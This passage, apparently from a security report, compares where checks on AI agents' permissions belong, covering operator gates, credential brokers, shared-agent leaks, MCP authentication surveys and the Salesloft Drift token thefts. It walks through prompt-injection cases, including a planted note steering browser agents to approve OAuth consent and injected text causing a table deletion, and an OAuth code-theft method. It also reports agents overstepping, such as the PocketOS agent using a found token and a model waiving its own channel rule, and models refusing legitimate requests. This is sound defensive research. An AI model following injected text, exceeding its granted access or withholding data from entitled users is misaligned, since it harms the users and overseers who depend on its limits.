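Several steps can also cause harm together even when each is permitted. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* describes a company agent that calls a second agent, which calls a tool, which sends data to an approved outside service. Each step looks acceptable, but the data may end up somewhere nobody meant to allow. Lee and Lee's design doesn't address this threat, though they think it "probably matters most" among those they list, because agents that plan are built to break goals into steps.

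A provider can catch a harmful sequence of actions if every step happens at its own resource, for instance by adding up ten $90 refunds. When the steps involve several services, the operator is better placed to check the whole sequence.

Sapien is an operator gate that does this. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy for the task using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so hidden text in an email or web page can't influence the policy. Suppose the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. Sapien's policy requires the agent to look up the transactions first, and allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount in those records.

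Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies against an attacker with full control of the agent. They counted an attack as stopped only if the policy left no way to carry it out. Sapien stopped 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Lists of permitted tools stopped about half as many attacks on Toolathlon. Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it.

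Still, 15–38% of the attacks on the longer tasks fitted within the policy. Each policy also covers only one task, so a harmful sequence of actions across several tasks could get through.

For an agent with a fixed job, the operator can write the rules once. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate whose rules can refer to earlier calls, and which tells the agent why it refused a call. Agents running on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it, and their success at the tasks didn't change significantly.

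#### AID-Guard

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, in which one approval leads to a different action from the one approved, or to the same action twice. In its example, a user approves one reimbursement email with a fixed recipient and attachment. A compromised agent could then swap the attachment. The mail service could also send the email but its confirmation could get lost, so that a retry sends a duplicate.

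AID-Guard handles the email as follows:

1. The user reviews and signs a list of exact actions.
2. When the agent proposes an action on the list, a gateway reserves one use of the approval and issues a capability for that request.
3. A separate component holds the account's credentials. Just before sending the request, it checks that the request hasn't changed and that the resource is in the expected state.
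4. If no reply arrives, the use stays reserved, and the agent can't get a replacement.
5. The gateway releases the use, or allows one new attempt, only after the provider confirms that the action didn't happen and that it will reject the old request if it arrives late.

Tests of AID-Guard with the payment company Stripe and the email service Resend produced no duplicates. These tests included 30 runs in which a confirmation and a cancellation overlapped, and ten in which AID-Guard crashed partway through. In a separate test where the attacker fully controlled the agent, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate actions.

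AID-Guard greatly reduced how much ordinary work the agents completed. In 48 harmless runs, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 with AID-Guard and 41 without it. For Qwen3 Max, the figures were 25 and 42. Most of the additional failures happened because the agent used a permitted function with values that didn't exactly match the list. In a later experiment, a looser approval, valid for three uses, raised the number of completed runs from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen. None of that experiment's 864 attack runs succeeded.

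The lists came from the benchmark's own correct solutions, so these tests don't show whether users could write good ones. The prototype also increased the median time per action from 2.9 seconds to 6.8.

AID-Guard stops an attacker from adding steps to an approved plan, but it doesn't check whether the approved steps together form a harmful sequence. In the tests with injected text, it let through 12 dangerous calls, all of which matched the approved list and only read channel names or messages. It then refused the later steps that the attacks needed. AID-Guard also needs the provider's cooperation. If a service can't confirm what happened to a request, the approval stays reserved until somebody finds out.

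### Rights an agent acquires while working

Some permitted actions give an agent new powers. For example, an agent that rents a server may receive a credential for it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues that approving a purchase doesn't settle how the agent may use what it bought.

Suppose a task allows the agent to spend $20 on one isolated server with read-only access. The agent orders one and pays the correct price, but the provider delivers a server with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A check of only the order and receipt can't catch this, because those records could be the same for a harmless server.

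Spending limits also don't stop actions that cost nothing. An agent whose task allows one worker program could register four free ones under different names. Refunding the purchase of a credential returns the money but doesn't necessarily cancel the credential.

Zhu and Wang put a broker between the agent and whatever it acquires. The broker quarantines each new credential and uses the provider's records to find out what the credential allows. It compares those permissions with the limits on everything the agent holds, including limits on combinations. The limits could, for instance, let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside, but not both. If the credential is within the limits, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, which checks the limits again at each use.

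In tests with five kinds of resource, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Another 18 cases used Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases worked, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start. Zhu and Wang chose these cases themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how the design handles cases they didn't think of.

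The design works only if everything the agent acquires goes through the broker and if the provider accurately reports what each credential allows. An agent that finds a token on disk, as the one at PocketOS did, gains new rights without the broker. Some providers already make part of this check. Amazon's AWS, for example, requires one permission to launch a server and another to give it a particular role.

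### Permissions too coarse for the application

A database can enforce its permissions correctly and still release confidential data. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes Ocean, an internal assistant at the software consultancy Evil Martians that answers employees' questions by writing database queries. Ocean could read the database but not change it, which seemed safe because most of the data was already open to the whole company.

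Then the company added peer reviews to the application, and its chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them. The developers tested this on demonstration data by simply asking Ocean for review assignments, feedback and scores. Ocean returned all of them, along with the reviewers' names, which the developers hadn't asked for.

The rules about who could see a review were in the application's code. Employees' normal requests went through that code, but Ocean sent its queries straight to the database, using the application's access instead of the employee's. This made Ocean a confused deputy, even though nobody was attacking it. The database software, SQLite, has no per-user permissions, so it couldn't have applied the rules itself.

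The developers considered giving Ocean a separate tool for each kind of question, but the list of tools would have kept growing. They now let it write its own queries only for tables that every employee may see in full. For other tables, it must use a tool that enforces the application's access rules for the person asking. For example, an employee can see which reviews they have to write, but not the scores. Ocean can't use a table unless a developer has written a rule for it. When the developers repeated their test, Ocean returned two review assignments without feedback or scores.

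At first, Ocean also refused some safe requests. When an employee asked for all current reviews, it replied that it had no tool for that. The developers changed its instructions to explain that "all" means everything the employee is allowed to see, and Ocean then answered the question under the same access rules.

Evil Martians runs the agent, the application and the database, so it could put the check in any of the three. The application was the right place because only its code contained the rules. Other companies face the same choice when they connect an agent directly to a database that people normally use through an application.

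### Use of data after a permitted read

Ocean's new tool protects the scores by never releasing them to the model. Lee and Lee tested the same approach for companies that share trade documents under contract. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the duty to hide them appeared only in the agent's instructions, and in none when ordinary software enforced it on the tool call and its result.

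In all seven cases tested, filtering out named fields still let through protected values that appeared elsewhere. For example, a filter that removes a "supplier" field may miss a supplier's name in a comment.

Once the model has the data, only controls on the operator's side, such as CaMeL, can restrict how the data is used. Lee and Lee leave open what happens when an agent passes data it may lawfully hold to another agent with fewer rights.

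### Agents that serve several people

If several people share an agent, a permitted read can become a leak even without any outside service. Silverlock gives the example of Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. Their shared agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can open. If Bob then asks the agent a question, its answer could reveal information from that source.

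If the agent uses what it read for Alice, it may leak the figures. If it uses only what Alice and Bob may both see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Reusing saved answers is also risky, because Bob could receive one prepared for Alice. Silverlock calls this "the multiplayer access control problem" and doesn't think anyone can fully solve it today.

The cautious option is to give the agent only the permissions that everyone shares. Okta, which sells identity software, recommends working out those shared permissions before the agent fetches anything. The 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of a chief financial officer's agent that answers questions in a chat channel and could reveal salaries, because it has the officer's access and the other members don't. Limited to shared permissions, the agent wouldn't retrieve the salaries.

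But the overlap changes whenever somebody joins or leaves, and it can only shrink as people join. Girouard's *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* describes an example agent from the identity company Keycard. The agent reads data with the permissions of the person asking, but it doesn't yet fully check who can see its answer. Girouard hasn't seen any vendor demonstrate such a check while people join and leave a channel.

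A similar problem arises when an agent accepts approvals from anyone in a shared channel, because people can then approve actions they aren't allowed to take themselves. At a Keycard meeting, an employee clicked to approve deleting an item from a project tracker. Keycard's software blocked the deletion because the employee didn't have that permission.

In Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), Claude works in shared Slack channels with its own accounts, and an administrator decides what it can reach in each channel. This keeps employees' private accounts out of the channel. But if the channel has access to a code repository, a member who can't open the repository can still ask Claude to read it. An administrator can prevent this by limiting the channel's access to what its least privileged member may see.

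Anthropic plans to add checks on the person making the request. Borah (2026) points out in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* that giving the agent its own identity shows who acted but does not determine who should see the result.

#### How well models keep secrets

Models can't yet make these decisions reliably on their own. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on simulated office tasks. In a typical case, the agent found four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that it should have withheld. Agents revealed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. The worst model leaked 26.7% of all sensitive items.

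Models that shared more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations but passed on only 53% of what the recipient needed, while Grok-3 had the most and passed on 95%. Another language model judged the messages, and its judgments matched people's 83% to 91% of the time.

These figures measure discretion when one person's agent writes to someone else, so they cover only part of the Alice-and-Bob problem. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that controlled several simulated users' access to data such as salaries.

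| Model | Privacy score | Usefulness to people with access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protected the data partly by failing to help people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, so a colleague who kept asking had a better chance of getting the data. GLM-5.3 balanced privacy and helpfulness best of the three, but even a small failure rate is a problem for a salary database.

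Silverlock suggests labelling each piece of data with the permissions the agent used to get it. Ordinary software would compare the labels with the permissions of whoever is asking, once before the data reaches the model and again before the answer goes out. The providers would have to supply the permissions, and the operator would have to keep the labels correct as the model combines data.

### Agents in a person's browser session

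A website recognises a signed-in user by the cookies in their browser. An agent that works in that browser sends the same cookies, so the website treats its clicks as the user's.

Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading pages on another, but an agent can read a page on one site and then act on a different one. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. A user asks an agent to summarise a page about a billing export. An attacker has planted a note there saying that an access review is holding up the export and instructing the agent to choose the positive option on a linked screen. The link leads to another service's consent page. Injected text of this kind led browser agents to authorise access that was not mentioned in the user's task.

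Consent pages rely on a person reading them, so the attack defeats one of OAuth's main protections. The service receives a valid approval from the user's own session.

An operator's gate could hide consent pages from the agent, much as Sharma and Grossman's AC4A hides parts of a calendar page.

Websites can also try to detect agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a system that detects them from the timing of requests, technical details of the connection, and behaviour such as mouse movements. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) compares people, automated browsers and agents on features such as screen size and how they handle cookies. Detection helps a website decide when to be careful, but developers can change many of these features, and a website that blocks every suspected agent will probably block some people too. For serious actions, it is better to ask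 the user to confirm on another device that the agent can't operate.

### Flaws in the checks themselves

Any of these checks can fail because of an error in its own code. Girouard describes two such errors in early versions of Keycard's agent. In one, the agent was supposed to post only in the channel where a request began, but the model could change a setting that waived the rule.

The other error was in a link for connecting an employee's account to Slack. The link included an unsigned Slack user ID, so an attacker could insert their own ID and send the link to a colleague. If the colleague logged in, the attacker could use the colleague's access, and the attacker's actions would be logged under the colleague's name. Keycard now signs the whole request.

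Large providers make similar mistakes. Okta describes a flaw that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found in ServiceNow's AI platform in 2025. The platform linked accounts using an email address and a secret that was the same for everyone. An attacker who knew an administrator's email address could impersonate that administrator and use AI agents with the same rights.

Mathematical proof can remove some errors. *LEANGUARD* proves that its program's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules. The proof doesn't show that the rules are right or that every request goes through the gate, and Railway's breach showed that the latter also matters.

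A second check helps most if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Silverlock recommends separate code for the harness and the network control, so that a bug in one doesn't disable the other. Both still depend on the same policy, so a mistake in the policy can affect both.

### The placements compared

The table assumes that each check works as intended.

| Threat | Inside the agent | Operator gate | Resource |
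|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Often stops it, because the agent has the user's goal | Stops it if a rule covers the case | Narrow permissions and undo periods limit the damage |
| Prompt injection | Lowers the success rate, but the text acts on the model | Stops actions outside its rules | Stops actions outside the token's permissions |
| Stolen token | No effect, because the thief doesn't need the agent | No effect once the thief has a usable copy | Can require a key, let the token expire or revoke it |
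| Hostile operator | Weak, because the operator can choose a model without refusals | No effect, because the operator controls it | Stops actions the account isn't allowed to take |
| Agent pursuing its own aim | Makes it rarer, but relies partly on the model at fault | Stops forbidden actions unless the agent finds a way around | Stops forbidden actions unless the agent finds a flaw |
| Permitted but unwanted action | Best chance, because the agent has the most context | Can ask the user first | Can cap the loss or allow time to undo it |
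| Harm from several permitted steps | Unreliable, because the model may not recognise the plan | Can check the sequence within a task | Can check only the steps at its own resource |
| Leakage after a permitted read | Unreliable, because models disclose too much | Can track data or close outward routes | Can only release less data |
| Rights acquired during a task | Weak, because the agent could use whatever it receives | Can hold back new credentials | Can report and limit what they allow |
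| Answers that reach the wrong person | Unreliable, especially in long conversations | Can check the audience if it has everyone's permissions | Can supply those permissions |
| Agent in a logged-in session | Lowers the rate of injected clicks | Can hide or block pages | Can't reliably recognise the agent, but can ask for confirmation elsewhere |
| Harm without a protected resource | The only check available | No effect, because there is no tool call | No effect, because there is no request |

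Stopping several of these threats requires both the operator and the provider. When an agent acquires rights during a task, the provider has to state what the credential allows, and the operator has to compare that with the task. When people share an agent, checking its answers requires the provider's record of each person's permissions and the operator's record of who will see the answer. To prevent leaks, the provider should leave out data that the task doesn't need, and the operator should control where the rest can go. When an agent works in a logged-in session, both browser restrictions and separate confirmation for serious actions are necessary.

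Actions that are permitted but that the user doesn't want need a different pair of safeguards. The agent has to understand what the user wants, and the provider has to limit the loss when the agent misunderstands. Neither checks at the resource nor checks inside the agent reliably prevent these actions.

None of the three checks reliably stops a harmful sequence of actions that runs across several operators, because no single party sees all the steps. They also don't apply when a hostile operator uses an open-weight model without refusals to cause harm that involves no protected resource.

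## What existing API permission systems show

The comparison so far assumes that each check works as intended. Companies have let outside software into their customers' accounts for well over a decade, so there is plenty of evidence about how permissions at the service perform in practice. Some failures happen because the provider offers no permission narrow enough for the job, and the provider has to build one. Others happen because nobody uses the narrow permission that already exists, which a better default may be enough to fix.

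### Software that requests too much

In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace for add-ons to services such as Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and found that 50 of them (81%) requested more data than they needed. The researchers didn't have the source code, so two of them independently used each app's description to judge what data it needed. An app may use data that its description doesn't mention, so the true figure could be lower. The researchers also picked the apps for variety rather than at random, so 81% is a poor estimate for the whole marketplace.

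Some of the excess occurs because the API offers no narrower permission. Uber has a feature that collects a user's itineraries from flight confirmation emails, and it has to request access to every message because Gmail has no narrower permission that would work. Google Calendar had a similar gap until Google added a permission that shows only when someone is free or busy. A scheduling app that needs only those times but still requests every event is asking for more access than it needs to. The 81% includes both kinds of case.

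Li and colleagues propose a workaround for missing permissions that doesn't need the provider's help. The user's own phone or computer fetches the email, picks out the flight confirmations and passes only those to the app. In a study with 100 participants, people were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse these narrower requests than the usual ones. But the user's device still needs the broad token, and the design assumes that the device is trustworthy, which is risky on a computer where an agent can read files, as the agent at PocketOS could.

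Databases have offered narrow permissions for decades, but developers often don't use them. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that connect agents to databases. They found 272 such servers among 10,862 public records and obtained the code of 254. For each, they compared the database privileges requested in its setup material with the operations in its code, using three levels (reading, changing data and administration).

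In 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the setup material requested a higher level of access than the code used. The similarity to the other study's 81% is a coincidence. Forty-seven servers requested complete control of the database, although 31 of those contained only commands for reading and adding records. One server's setup material recommended a superuser account for reading three tables. Separately, 46 of the 254 had working passwords or other database credentials written into their code.

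Comparing privileges with code is more objective than judging an app by its description, but it misses queries that are set only when the server runs, so some servers may need more privileges than their code suggests. It also counts a server as correctly limited if the server can read every table but needs only one. The setup material shows what developers recommend, and a careful operator may grant less.

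Older research found that excess permissions were less common on phones. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) cites work in which about a third of Android apps had more permissions than they needed. The platforms and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the problem predates AI agents.

Ma and colleagues also built a control for databases whose accounts are too broad. It runs on the machine that hosts both the MCP server and the database:

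1. The operator gives each server process a ceiling, such as read-only.
2. When a process sends a command to the database, the control identifies the process and works out which level the command needs.
3. If the command needs a higher level than the ceiling allows, the control blocks it before it reaches the database.

In a demonstration, manipulated text led a reporting server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command because the server's account had administrator rights. When set to a read-only limit, the control blocked the same command. On 123 working servers, it added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%.

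A separate read-only account for the reporting server would also have stopped the deletion, and Ma and colleagues call such accounts a strong baseline. Operators often skip them because setting them up means coordinating accounts and rules across the server and the database, so the new control mostly makes up for the lack of separate accounts.

### How tool servers identify their callers

Narrow permissions don't help much if a server lets anyone in. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed census of how MCP servers identify their callers. The team used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidate addresses, then sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection. 7,973 responded as live servers. The team checked 100 of these by hand and found that one was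 not an MCP server.

| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

About 70% of the servers used either a static credential or no credential. A static key blocks people who don't have it, but it is usually a bearer credential that works until somebody replaces it, like the token in the PocketOS case.

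The 40.55% is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers that the team examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

A newer but smaller survey, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), tested 414 servers in July and found that 91.8% didn't use OAuth. The 91.8% includes servers with static keys, so it isn't comparable to the 40.55%. The sample also probably contains too many open servers, because the tests involved using the servers' functions, which is easier on open ones. Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% were gone three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments.

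Some of the open servers would be dangerous if they were real. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026, of which 687 offered control of a computer, for example by running commands. Censys read the servers' descriptions of their tools but did not try the tools. It thinks one server, which appeared to expose many API keys, was most likely a decoy for catching attackers or a fabricated test.

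MCP has had rules for OAuth since March 2025, but authorization remains optional and often goes unused. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) offers some evidence that defaults affect whether servers require authentication. Sohail tested 56 servers on Smithery, a hosting platform whose gateway requires OAuth for all of them. Fifty-three required authentication, none was open, and three connections failed. Of 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required authentication and seven were open.

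The sample is small, the data date from June 2025, and developers who choose Smithery may already be more careful. But developers on Smithery get authentication without having to do anything, which plausibly explains the result.

#### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common group, which affected 96.6% of them, involved Dynamic Client Registration, the method by which a client registers itself with a server. An attack can work like this:

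1. An attacker registers a client and gives their own web address as the place to send authorization codes. The server accepts the address without checking it.
2. The attacker sends Ana a link to the server's genuine consent page.
3. Ana approves the request, and the server sends the code to the attacker.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token to her account.

PKCE, which protects against stolen codes, doesn't help in this case because the attacker started the process and therefore knows the secret that goes with the code.

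The 119 servers aren't typical of all servers that use OAuth. The team tested only servers that support Dynamic Client Registration, and it had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, which are probably among the better protected. The current version of MCP keeps Dynamic Client Registration only for compatibility, so the problem should shrink as developers update their servers.

The census also measures only whether a server identifies its callers. A server can require OAuth from Ana's agent but still run every query through a database account with complete control.

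### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that connected Drift to those companies' accounts at other services. Many of the accounts were at Salesforce, where companies keep their sales and support records.

According to Salesloft's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then reached Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took the customers' tokens.

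*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. The tokens gave access to support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities. The thief then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other services. Salesforce's servers received valid tokens, so the theft did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's own software.

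Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. That number is closer to a count of targets than of confirmed thefts. It includes the identity company Okta, where the attempt failed, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. When that article appeared, nearly 40 companies had publicly said they were affected.

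#### What one customer's logs show

Cloudflare (2025) used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it. It later reconstructed the theft from its logs.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The thief logs in with the stolen credential and lists every type of record |
| 14 August | The thief counts accounts, contacts and users, and looks up the limits on API use |
| 16 August | The thief counts the support cases |
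| 17 August | The thief exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Salesforce limited API use, but the thief looked up the limits first and stayed within them. Limits that let a company move its own records are far too high for a chat tool like Drift, which probably never needs to export every support case. A limit based on Drift's normal use could have stopped the export or at least slowed it.

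Revocation worked as intended when Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, but for Cloudflare this came three days after the export. As at Railway, revocation also cut off honest customers. The connection between Salesforce and Salesloft didn't return until 7 September, according to SecurityWeek.

It couldn't undo the leak of other credentials either. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help, and had to replace them all. Because of such credentials, permission to read support cases could also give access to many customers' systems.

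Permissions did limit the harm in one part of the attack. The thief also had tokens for Drift's email feature and used them to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Larsen and colleagues say the thief could reach only the mailboxes connected to Drift, not others at the same companies.

#### A control that most customers didn't set up

Okta used Drift too, and the thief had Okta's token. In *The Salesloft incident* (2025), Okta explains that it had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from approved internet addresses. The thief connected from an address that wasn't approved, so Salesforce refused the connection.

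Salesforce offered this control to its customers, and Drift had published the addresses it used, but many companies hadn't set it up. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setup can take days or weeks of testing but should take a few clicks.

Salesforce customers could restrict which addresses requests came from, but often didn't. Many other services don't offer this control. It isn't a complete defence, because if an intruder had sent requests from Drift's own servers, they would have come from an approved address.

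The security company Zscaler could also have revoked its Drift token when it stopped using Drift in July, before the thefts. The token still worked because Zscaler planned to retire it at the end of August. Automatic expiry would have to be fairly quick to prevent this. Li and colleagues note that most OAuth providers end an app's access only after six months without use, and some never do. A six-month rule would have left Zscaler's token active until the following January.

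In October 2025, thieves used the same method again to steal tokens from Gainsight, another company with access to its customers' Salesforce records (Okta, *First Drift, now Gainsight*, 2025). The theft involved more than 200 organisations. Gainsight had also published its addresses, and Okta again avoided a breach. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed in June 2026 that a similar theft through the business intelligence platform Klue had affected them.

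Okta sells identity software and benefits from this story, but two failed thefts are good evidence that the address check worked. They also show that customers are slow to adopt a control that takes effort to set up, even after a widely reported attack.

Consent pages helped less. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the Drift, Gainsight and Klue thefts to the ShinyHunters group, though Google tracks the Drift thief separately, as UNC6395. According to SC Media, before the group turned to vendors, it tricked Salesforce users into authorising a malicious copy of a data-loading tool, even though they saw the request before approving it.

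#### The GitHub tokens stolen in 2022

A similar theft three years earlier involved Heroku and Travis CI, two services that developers connect to their code on GitHub. According to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), an attacker stole the OAuth tokens that GitHub users had given these services and used them to download data from dozens of organisations, including npm, which distributes JavaScript packages.

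SecurityWeek reports that the downloaded code apparently contained a key to npm's cloud account, which the attacker used. As in the Drift case, the attacker used permission to read one service to get a credential for another. GitHub noticed the intrusion on 12 April, and within two days it told the two companies and asked them to revoke the tokens. In the Drift case, Zscaler received its first alert from Salesforce a week after the thefts ended.

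### Reviewing apps and withdrawing permissions

A provider can also decide which developers may request a permission, or stop offering it, and Facebook did both. Until 2015, a person who installed a Facebook app could give it information about their friends, such as the pages they liked, without the friends' consent. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that used this permission. Facebook estimated in 2018 that the quiz's developer may have passed data about up to 87 million people, or about 320 for each installation, to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

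Friends could block this sharing in their privacy settings, but it was on by default. In April 2014, Facebook announced it would withdraw the permission, and existing apps lost it a year later. Facebook also began to review apps that requested more than basic information. After the scandal broke in 2018, it added a rule that ended an app's access to a person's data if the person had not used the app for three months.

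Withdrawing the permission protected everyone, including people who had never opened their settings, and it didn't depend on Facebook recognising a dishonest developer. But it came too late for the data the quiz had already collected. Facebook could only ask the holders to delete that data.

For Gmail, Google instead kept the broad permissions and reviewed the apps that used them. According to MediaPost's *Google's Demand For Costly Security Assessments Hurting Small Developers*, Google tightened its rules in October 2018, after The Wall Street Journal reported that app developers had sifted through hundreds of millions of Gmail messages. Google first checked whether an app had an appropriate purpose and requested the minimum access. An outside assessor then examined the app's security, and the developer had to pay for the assessment even if the app failed.

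The assessment cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more a year, according to The Register's *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (2019). James Ivings, co-founder of the small company SquareCat, told The Register that the company would probably have to shut down. Clean Email, whose app tidies mailboxes, supported stronger security but told TechSpot that the fee would put independent developers out of business. Both companies were predicting the effect of a fee they didn't want to pay, so their statements don't show how many apps closed.

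Google enforced the rule. The developer of an app called Wordzen skipped the assessment and lost full access to Gmail in January 2020, according to GMass' *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit*.

The cost seems to have fallen for at least some developers. Inbox Dog, a small vendor, says its assessment costs about $550 a year. It says that during the process it also limited how fast someone could create keys and gave users a way to delete theirs. These are useful improvements, but we can't tell from one vendor's account how much safer the review made Gmail apps overall.

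According to Google's *Restricted scope verification*, apps that can access the most sensitive data through a server need a yearly assessment. Drift's email feature read mailboxes this way, and any assessment it had passed didn't keep its tokens safe.

The review also left the permissions themselves too broad. Google can require a travel app to request only the narrowest permission it needs, but the narrowest one that lets an app read flight confirmations still covers every message in the mailbox.

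### How far the evidence applies to agents

The evidence on stolen tokens applies almost unchanged to AI agents. The thief used Drift's tokens without going through Drift, so it made no difference that Drift was an AI agent. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers may hold as many valuable tokens as Salesloft did.

The address restriction that protected Okta is harder to use with agents, though. Drift connected from a known set of addresses, but a coding agent on a laptop connects from wherever its user is. Agents in a shared cloud service may have stable addresses, but they may share them with other customers' agents. Tokens tied to a key avoid this problem, and Bradbury thinks they would have prevented the Drift thefts, but neither they nor address restrictions help against prompt injection.

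Over-granting is likely to be worse with agents. Most of the apps that Li and colleagues studied had fairly predictable needs that their developers could have declared in advance: 7 needed data only at installation, 36 when the user did something, and 19 on a schedule. An AI assistant may summarise one file in the morning and reorganise a whole folder in the afternoon. If its developer has to choose one set of permissions for both tasks, that set will be too broad for the first.

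This also makes over-granting harder to measure, because whether an agent has too much access depends on its current task. The database study has this problem with servers that offer a general tool for running any query, because the code doesn't show which queries a model will write.

Agents have one advantage over older apps, which often request every permission at the start, as Zoom does when it asks for full access to a Google calendar at installation. With step-up authorization, an agent's harness can request a permission only when a task requires it. But users approved the malicious Salesforce tool, which gives reason to doubt that people will read such requests.

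The same excess permissions will also probably cause more harm with agents than with ordinary programs, although these studies don't measure how much more. An ordinary reporting program with administrator rights won't delete a table unless it has a bug or somebody takes it over. An agent can use such a right on its own initiative, as the one at PocketOS did, or because hidden text prompts it to.

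Unusual behaviour is also harder to spot in a general assistant. Okta points out that a provider can detect misuse more easily when a connection's behaviour is usually consistent. A chat tool that suddenly exports every support case should stand out, but a general assistant may do the same because its user asked for a report on last year's complaints.

Reviews like Google's would have to change too. Google allows only certain types of app to use its most sensitive permissions, but a general assistant could fit several types on the same day. Its developer can also replace the model between yearly assessments. A reviewer can still check how the developer stores its tokens, which doesn't depend on the model. However, Zscaler's security chief said that Salesloft had passed his company's security questionnaire, so reviewers have to do more than ask the developer.

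Finally, an agent can gain access that didn't exist at the time of review, such as a credential for a server it has just rented. Wider use of OAuth wouldn't solve this because, as Zhu and Wang point out, MCP can carry the authorization for the call that creates a resource but doesn't define what that resource lets the agent do.

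## Why services adopt such checks or hold back

Narrow permissions and undo periods cost the provider money, but most of the losses they prevent might otherwise have fallen on customers. So a check can be worth its cost overall and still not be worth it for the provider.

### The provider's decision

A provider has a financial reason to adopt a check when

*sL* + *G* > *C* + *F*.

*L* is the loss the check would prevent in an average year, and *s* is the share of that loss the provider would otherwise bear. *G* is the profit from business the check brings in. *C* is the yearly cost of building and running the check, and *F* is the profit lost to friction, for example when customers give up at a confirmation page.

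The figures below are invented. The bank is considering a confirmation step for payments by agents, and the small software service is considering narrower tokens.

| | Bank | Small software service |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented (*L*) | $10 million | $400,000 |
| Provider's share (*s*) | 60% | 5% |
| Loss the provider avoids (*sL*) | $6 million | $20,000 |
| Business gained (*G*) | $1 million | $30,000 |
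| Cost (*C*) | $3 million | $120,000 |
| Friction (*F*) | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Comparison | $7 million > $5 million | $50,000 < $140,000 |
| Decision | Adopt | Don't adopt |

Changing only who bears the loss can reverse both decisions. If the bank's customers had to absorb 90% of the loss, the bank would gain $2 million from a check that costs it $5 million, so it would drop the check. If the software service had to cover half of its customers' losses, it would gain $230,000 from tokens that cost it $140,000, so it would build them. Each company breaks even when its share of the loss is *s* = (*C* + *F* − *G*) / *L*, which is 40% for the bank and 27.5% for the service.

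In principle, the service's customers could pay for the check. If there are 10,000 of them, $9 from each would close the gap, and each would avoid $38 of expected losses a year. But customers can rarely judge a token system before something goes wrong. PocketOS, for example, learned what its token could do only when the agent used it.

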